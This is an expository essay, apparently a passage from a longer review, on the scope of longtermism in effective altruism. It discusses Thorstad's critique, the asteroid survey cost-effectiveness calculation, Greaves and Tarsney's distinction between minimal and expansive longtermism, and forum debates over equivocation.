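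Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors could pay for research to discover better options. In the talk, Thorstad accepts this for extinction risk, which could absorb trillions of dollars. But a few billion might completely solve a problem like parasitic worms, and he thinks that searching millions of regions for the one with the best far-future effects would cost more than it was worth. The argument from unawareness does not apply, however, to a donor who already knows of a swamping option.

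### The asteroid survey

Thorstad concedes that there has been at least one plausible case. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, at a cost of $70 million. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 6,000 centuries. Thorstad cautiously assumes that the survey can predict impacts only for the next century, and that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. He puts the range of estimates for the expected number of future lives at 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵.

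With the lowest of these, he puts the cost at about $7 per future life, far below the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life today. This is an arithmetical error. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he multiplied by the probability of an impact, but one gets $7 only by leaving that probability out. With it, the sum is

10¹³ × (1 / 6,000) × (1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 1,670 lives, and $70 million / 1,670 ≈ $42,000 per life.

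The $7 figure appears in the talk and the working paper, and Thorstad kept it in the version that the journal accepted.

At $42,000 per life, the survey is about a tenth as cost-effective as bednets, so on the lowest estimate it is not a swamping option. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the cost falls to about $4,200 per life, roughly level with bednets. The calculation also assumes that a warning would always prevent the extinction. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, a possibility Thorstad considers, it would take about 10¹⁷ future lives for the survey to match bednets. Many longtermists expect far more than that, so they can still accept his conclusion, but the conservative figures he chose do not firmly support it.

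Thorstad thinks longtermists overestimate the size of the future population. Mathers summarises two of his reasons: preventing one catastrophe leaves us exposed to others, and birth rates fall as countries grow richer. Ryan Greenblatt replied on the forum that very large populations are still not vanishingly unlikely, since some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group opposes them.

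Thorstad's main point is that the survey is unusual. Its benefit, survival, can last a very long time. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and NASA scientists estimated the probability of an impact. Whether preventing extinction is good depends only on whether humanity's continued existence is good. Congress also already knew of a feasible programme. In the talk, Thorstad adds that nearly all of the survey's long-term value comes through a single causal path, the change in the chance of extinction. Treating children for worms, by contrast, could affect the far future in countless ways, none of which matters most.

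### From childhood blindness to existential risk

Thorstad made the argument more ambitious as he revised it. In the talk, he accepted longtermism for philanthropists who are free to support any cause, and said this was why he did not call himself a sceptic. He aimed to limit it elsewhere, especially in choices within one cause. The abstract the Global Priorities Institute circulated at that stage has the same emphasis.

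The working paper is dated June 2021 on its cover but cites works from 2022, so it is a later revision. In the introduction, Thorstad argues that the scope of longtermism "may be narrower than many longtermists suppose". His second case, after the asteroid survey, is Beckstead's example of curing childhood blindness. He argues that if bombing often has no lasting effect on a city's economy, one more healthy worker is unlikely to have a lasting effect on a nation's. A treated child might grow up to fight climate change or become one of the world's worst polluters. Even if she founded a world government, we could not be sure whether it would lead to lasting peace or to tyranny.

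In the introduction to the accepted version, Thorstad writes that the scope is "far narrower" than many longtermists suppose, although the abstract still says "may be narrower". He now attributes rapid diminution to "most" options rather than "many". He also says that longtermists have the burden of showing, case by case, that his three factors are absent or do not matter. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists the article as forthcoming in the journal, without a publication date. Thorstad must have finished this version after November 2023, because it discusses events from that month.

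The accepted version also replaces childhood blindness with existential risk, including engineered pandemics and AI, as a test case. This is a much harder test because longtermists most want to fund work on these risks. Thorstad poses a dilemma about rapid diminution. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, since another will probably follow. If existential risk is low, there are few catastrophes to prevent, and they are hard to identify.

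A simple calculation shows how both halves can be true. Suppose the risk is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of that future by r, so the expected gain is r × 1/r, or exactly one century. This is a 20 percent chance of five centuries if the risk is 20 percent, and a 0.1 percent chance of a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 percent. A century of ten billion lives is an enormous benefit, but far smaller than the 100 trillion lives in the basic argument for longtermism.

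The calculation does not hold if risk falls later. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century, removing this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries. The dilemma is therefore much weaker against longtermists who think we live in an unusually dangerous time.

Thorstad also doubts that philanthropists can change the course of industries as rich as AI and biotechnology. By his account, effective altruists put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. They came to doubt the company's commitment to safety and lost their board seats after a dispute in late 2023. He sees washing out here too, because the money may have helped to build a company that will develop dangerous AI. One bad outcome shows that the risk of backfiring is real, though it cannot settle the expected value of the next grant.

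Thorstad's treatment of option unawareness is less convincing. He notes that many critics doubt whether AI safety research, for example, does much good. But donors know that they can fund it. The critics doubt the option's value, which falls under the other two factors.

### Can donors always choose asteroids?

In the forum discussion, trammell argued that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted Thorstad before he wrote the paper. They had argued that a donation to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring, does more than twice as much good in the long term as a donation to GiveWell's top charity does in the short term. Since anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to one of these organisations, every such decision includes a swamping option, even if rapid diminution and washing out affect almost everything else a donor could do.

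A factor of two is enough to make the best use of a dollar a swamping option. Suppose the most good a dollar can do in the short term is one unit. If asteroid monitoring does more than two units of good, the best use of the dollar must also do more than two. At most one of those units can come from the short term, so more than one must come from the long term. Thorstad's definition also requires the best use to be near-best for the far future, and guaranteeing that takes a factor of about ten.

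Greaves and MacAskill's own figures support the premise only if the future is large enough. Their 2019 draft cites an estimate by Matheny that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save an expected 8 billion years of life, or one year for every $2.50. Bednets cost about $130 per year of life, if each $4,000 saves someone who lives another thirty years. On the restricted estimate in their 2021 paper, however, asteroid monitoring is far less cost-effective than bednets. It overtakes them only if the number of future people is somewhere above 10¹⁶.

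Another commenter, titotal, answered that Thorstad had already treated asteroids as a special case. But trammell pointed out that the scope in question is the range of decisions to which longtermism applies, and that every decision about where to give includes the option of funding work on asteroids. This is correct, and Thorstad had said much the same about unrestricted philanthropy in his talk. The later versions no longer include that general concession. The point would not apply to an official choosing between two deworming programmes, who has no authority to spend the money on telescopes.

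A commenter called David T instead questioned the premise about asteroids. The monitoring we need may already have enough funding, in which case another dollar would do little. On Thorstad's inputs, if finding the last 5 percent of large asteroids cost as much as finding the first 95 percent, each life saved would cost about twenty times the survey's original figure. David T also noted that many longtermists expect serious danger from AI within decades. An asteroid survey is worth less if something else is likely to end the future it protects, just as nullifying events lower the value of survival in Tarsney's models.

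Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, not asteroids. It felt to him like a "motte and bailey", a form of equivocation, to defend longtermism with the asteroid case and then spend the money on AI. trammell replied that most longtermists think other projects are even better than asteroid monitoring, and that Greaves and MacAskill use it as a conservative example for readers who doubt those projects. This is a good answer to the question of how many decisions longtermism covers, since one sufficiently good option is enough. But it gives a donor no reason to prefer AI safety to telescopes, and trammell said he was defending neither AI spending nor longtermism itself.

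In the end trammell accepted David T's points about funding and AI as "perfectly reasonable" grounds for rejecting the premise, but saw no such argument in Thorstad's paper. This reading of the paper is nearly right. In the accepted version, Thorstad mentions that other existential risks could greatly reduce the number of future lives at stake, but then grants the longtermist's valuation of the asteroid survey for the sake of argument.

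## Minimal and expansive longtermism, and the charge of equivocation, from 2023

Longtermism may be true of a donor's decisions, because a donor can always fund an asteroid survey, but false of the decisions of an official in charge of deworming, who cannot. Greaves and Tarsney examined this difference in a 2023 working paper, which became a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Greaves had written the standard defence of strong longtermism with MacAskill, so the chapter is partly a comment on her earlier work.

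They grant the premises of the standard argument and focus on technological risks, such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. On those premises, reducing these risks does far more expected good than anything we could do for the near future, so effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important actions open to us.

The usual conclusion is the broader claim that far-future effects are the most important feature of "our actions today". Greaves and Tarsney warn that this last step may be "importantly misleading" even if it is correct. The argument most directly supports only minimal longtermism, which holds that far-future considerations make it extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources towards these technological risks. Expansive longtermism goes further on three questions.

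| Question | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of action greatly improve the far future? | Perhaps only direct work on a few technological risks | A very wide variety, with little else in common |
| In how many decisions does the far future matter most? | Perhaps only those of a few key decision-makers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much could we spend before this stopped being true? | Perhaps less than 2 percent of world GDP | More than 50 percent, probably for decades |

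The middle column shows what minimal longtermism leaves open, so a minimal longtermist need not deny the claims in the right-hand column. One can also be expansive about one question and minimal about another. Greaves and Tarsney say that expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative than those for minimal longtermism.

On the first question, they find more good projects than a strict minimalist might expect. More than half of the world's countries have health systems below the minimum international standard. Raising them to that standard would help to contain pandemics, and is probably a better use of money than bednets even if we count only the reduction in extinction risk. They also see promise in patient philanthropy, which means investing money now for altruists to spend much later, and in work that speeds up space settlement. They doubt the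 case for economic growth on Earth, because if welfare eventually levels off, faster growth only gets us to that level sooner. They are very unsure about improving moral values or political institutions, since people have competed to do that for thousands of years and nothing clearly makes the improvements last.

### From donations to breakfast

The standard argument has no direct implications for a choice in which none of the good projects it lists is an option. A transport minister, for example, cannot give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, because the courts or other parts of the government would stop her. Similarly, someone choosing between Cheerios and peanut butter toast is not also choosing whether to negotiate a nuclear treaty.

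Money is one link between everyday choices and the far future. Greaves and Tarsney imagine an employee who has promised to give half of what remains in her bank account each month to an organisation working against engineered pandemics. Whenever her options differ in price, her choice changes how much she donates. In Thorstad's simpler example, he eats a cheaper breakfast cereal and donates the saving to reduce existential risk.

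Thorstad uses the cereal example to introduce an argument about astronomical stakes, but the example does not depend on them. If a bednet donation of $4,000 gives someone another thirty years, $1 buys nearly three days of life, which matters more than a nicer breakfast. If a dollar spent on existential risk does ten times as much good, that dollar is worth nearly a month of life. Choosing a cereal is then a choice about where to give a dollar, and longtermism can cover it for the same reason that it covers philanthropy.

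However, most people donate nothing to reduce existential risk, and many choices, such as which park to visit with the children, barely affect anyone's finances. To cover these cases, an expansive longtermist can appeal to astronomical stakes. On this argument, the future is so large that almost any change in the chance of an existential catastrophe, however indirectly caused, outweighs every near-term consideration.

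Suppose that going to one park rather than another raises expected spending on existential risk by a hundred-millionth of a dollar. If that spending does 100 times as much good as spending on bednets, the effect is worth a quarter of a second of someone's life, and the choice should depend on which park the children prefer. If it does ten billion times as much good as spending on bednets, the effect is worth nine months of life.

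Greaves and Tarsney draw the same contrast, between an advantage of one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and one of 10 to 15 orders. Thorstad agrees that the argument would seem to succeed if reducing existential risk were perhaps ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than its rivals, but he thinks it is much less plausible if the advantage is at most a few orders. He cites his other papers to argue that in many circumstances the value of reducing existential risk is not astronomical. He is right that the expansive longtermist has to show a large enough advantage, though there is no single threshold, because the advantage needed depends on how weak the link is.

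In the comments on Manheim's 2021 post, Darius Meissner pointed out that the long term could be some 10³⁰ times as valuable as the near term without any project being 10³⁰ times as cost-effective as its rivals. Claiming such a gap between projects would require extraordinary confidence about the long-run effects of both the project and its rivals. One commenter who tentatively accepted a very large gap had in mind a factor of about 1,000, which would make the trip to the park worth less than three seconds of life. Tarsney's lower bound is 47 times the value of public health without Dyson spheres, which is below that factor, and over 100 billion times with a small chance of them, which is far above it.

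The other argument for wide scope, which does not depend on donations, is what Greaves and Tarsney call the many levers argument. They credit it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about the schoolteacher Bob. Many features of society probably make some difference to the far future, including economic growth, population, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of states. There are reasons to think faster growth is good in the long run and reasons to think it is bad, but they are unlikely to cancel exactly. Nearly every choice slightly affects at least one of these features. An expensive breakfast leaves you less to save, which slightly lowers expected growth, while a nutritious one makes you more productive, which slightly raises it. On this argument, the future is so vast that even these small effects matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

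Thorstad replies in a footnote that rapid diminution and washing out show why such influences often do not swamp short-term effects. This helps only if the stakes are limited, because with high enough stakes, even the small effect left after the good and bad mostly cancel could decide the matter. Also, someone who does not know whether growth is good for the far future cannot use its long-term effects to choose a breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney suggest, when discussing moral values and institutions, that where probabilities are guesswork we might start by assuming that any choice has an extremely small effect on the long term, and then update very little. That advice seems even more appropriate for breakfast. They judge both routes suggestive but inconclusive, and call it "extremely unclear" how to assign the numbers.

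They also assume for simplicity that expected value is the right way to compare options. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, a forum essay on the Oxford volume, questions this assumption. It draws on the idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. If two options are on a par, a slightly better far future under one need not make that option better overall. The objection could apply to minimal longtermism too, though a large enough improvement can still make one of the options better.

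### How much money longtermism would take

The size of the advantage also determines how much we should spend. Greaves and Tarsney consider a world that divides its money between present consumption and reducing existential risk. They assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending on either adds the same amount of value. The world currently spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001 percent of GDP, on existential risk. Let R be how many times more good an extra dollar does there than in the hands of someone living on $500 a year. Their assumptions then imply that

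best share of world GDP for existential risk = R / (R + 4,000).

The figure of 4,000 comes from the cost of giving everyone in the world $500 a year, which would take 4 percent of GDP, or 4,000 times what we now spend on existential risk. If R is 10, the best share is about 0.25 percent. It rises to 2 percent when R is about 82, 50 percent when R is 4,000, and 71 percent when R is 10,000. At 71 percent, each person would have about $3,570 a year left to live on.

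Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the advantage at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they find this range reasonable. They admit that the case for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive. The formula also fails at the extremes. If R were ten billion, it would leave each person half a cent a year, too little for anyone to work on existential risk or anything else. Still, it shows a problem with appealing to astronomical stakes. Someone who says the stakes are high enough to determine which park we should visit will find it hard to explain why we should spend only a few percent of GDP on the long-term future.

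High spending on protecting the future need not make life grim. In one of their scenarios, most people work in industries such as asteroid deflection and counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have little healthcare or art. In the other, direct work on the risks soon reaches diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to protect the future are good government, education and prosperity. They find the first scenario somewhat less plausible, because people would probably burn out or rebel.

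### Four ways to retreat

A longtermist facing objections can weaken the thesis in four ways. They can say that the far future is important but not most important, limit the thesis to a few decisions instead of nearly all, claim only what would be best and not what we ought to do, or reduce the resources it calls for from half of world GDP to a percent or two.

Minimal longtermism applies to fewer decisions than expansive longtermism and may call for fewer resources, but it still gives the far future strong weight where it applies. Its wording, "extremely important", is a little softer than "most important", but the argument behind it is that, for a philanthropist free to choose any cause, the far-future benefits of reducing existential risk vastly exceed any near-term benefit. A weak longtermist could tell the same philanthropist that malaria and pandemics both deserve money and leave the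 balance open. In everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, the weak longtermist might still give the far future a little weight, while the minimal longtermist can ignore it. Neither weak nor minimal longtermism implies the other, so someone who moves from expansive to minimal longtermism has not fallen back on the claim that the future is one priority among many.

Even someone who accepts that the grim scenario is best can retreat from claims about duty to claims about which options are best. Greaves and Tarsney present all their theses as claims of the second kind. If the best option seems to demand too much, they would sooner reject the duty always to do what is best than change the ranking of options. They add that if a grim world were best, we would more plausibly have a duty to move some way towards it than no duty at all. In 2019, by contrast, Greaves and MacAskill argued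 from what is best to what we ought to do, and said that this required the longtermist option to be enormously better. A longtermist who defends only a modest advantage but claims a sweeping duty is missing that premise.

### When a retreat is equivocation

Someone equivocates when they support a claim in one sense and then draw a conclusion that relies on another. A longtermist would equivocate if they showed that the far future should decide which cause a philanthropist chooses, then concluded from this that it should also decide a transport minister's bus routes. Someone who openly narrows their claim, and draws only the conclusions that the narrower claim supports, is revising their view, not equivocating.

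Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney accuses longtermists of equivocation in his paper. Thorstad says in a footnote that Greaves and MacAskill restricted the scope of their thesis between 2019 and 2021. He uses the older wording to avoid ruling out wider versions, which he thinks Greaves and MacAskill still sympathise with.

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill openly generalised from Shivani's decision to a wide class of decisions. Their further examples gave thin support, which made the argument weak but not equivocal. The narrowing in 2021 was also open, but readers could easily miss it because the Global Priorities Institute announced a new definition without mentioning that it covered fewer decisions. Anyone who relies on the argument about philanthropy but still takes "our actions today" to cover daily life is taking the step that Greaves and Tarsney warn against.

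The complaint about weight has more merit. Manheim had named MacAskill and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, as typical strong longtermists. Ord replied in the comments that he did not think he was one, at least on the 2019 definition, and compared longtermism to environmentalism, which makes the environment a core concern but not the only one. MacAskill agreed with the comparison. He explained that philosophers argue forcefully for a view in an article without stating everything they believe, and that Greaves herself did not know whether she accepted strong longtermism. He had suggested revising the paper to say that it would "explore the case" for the view rather than defend it.

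Manheim then corrected his post, but noted that several commenters did hold the strong view. MacAskill's explanation is believable, but it does not show that readers were careless. The 2019 paper says "we believe" that both forms of strong longtermism are "of the utmost importance". Its authors sounded more certain than they were, which is a different fault from switching between two theses.

MacAskill's book comes closer to equivocation. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that MacAskill calls his premises simple and uncontroversial, namely that future people count, that there could be many of them and that we can make their lives better. Yet MacAskill also says that taking these premises seriously amounts to "a moral revolution". Plant replies that the same could be said of philosophers, but that would not make helping them a key moral priority. MacAskill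 never defines "key priority" or says how much weight to give the future. Plant also points out that the book's main concerns, such as pandemics, war and AI, are things we already have reason to care about.

A weak thesis could still have radical consequences if, as Manheim thinks, almost any non-trivial weight on the far future would greatly change what society does now. That would answer part of the objection, but Manheim's claim has to be shown, and it depends on how much weight "key" implies. The book's practical advice mostly fits the weak thesis, but its talk of a revolution needs either the strong thesis or the further argument that Plant asks for.

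Karthik Tadepalli's complaint in the 2025 forum discussion, that longtermists defend asteroid monitoring and then fund AI safety, involves none of the four retreats, because only the project changes, not the weight or the type of decision. In a motte and bailey, someone holds an ambitious position but retreats to a safer one when challenged. Here the safer position would be the case for asteroid monitoring. But trammell added that Greaves and MacAskill had deliberately framed their thesis without specifying which actions were best, so a longtermist can defend it with asteroids without switching to another thesis. A longtermist would equivocate only by treating the asteroid case as evidence for AI safety, which needs its own estimates of risk and of what money can achieve.

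Greaves and Tarsney raise a similar concern about funders. They cite Longview Philanthropy, which listed longtermism as a core value on its website, as an organisation that uses the broad label rather than naming particular risks. They argue that if reducing technological risks is the only effective way to improve the far future, naming those risks would be equally true and more informative. The broad label could lead people to overrate "hopelessly intractable" projects by grouping them with much better ones. A funder would make this mistake by supporting a campaign to improve humanity's values permanently based on calculations about pandemics.
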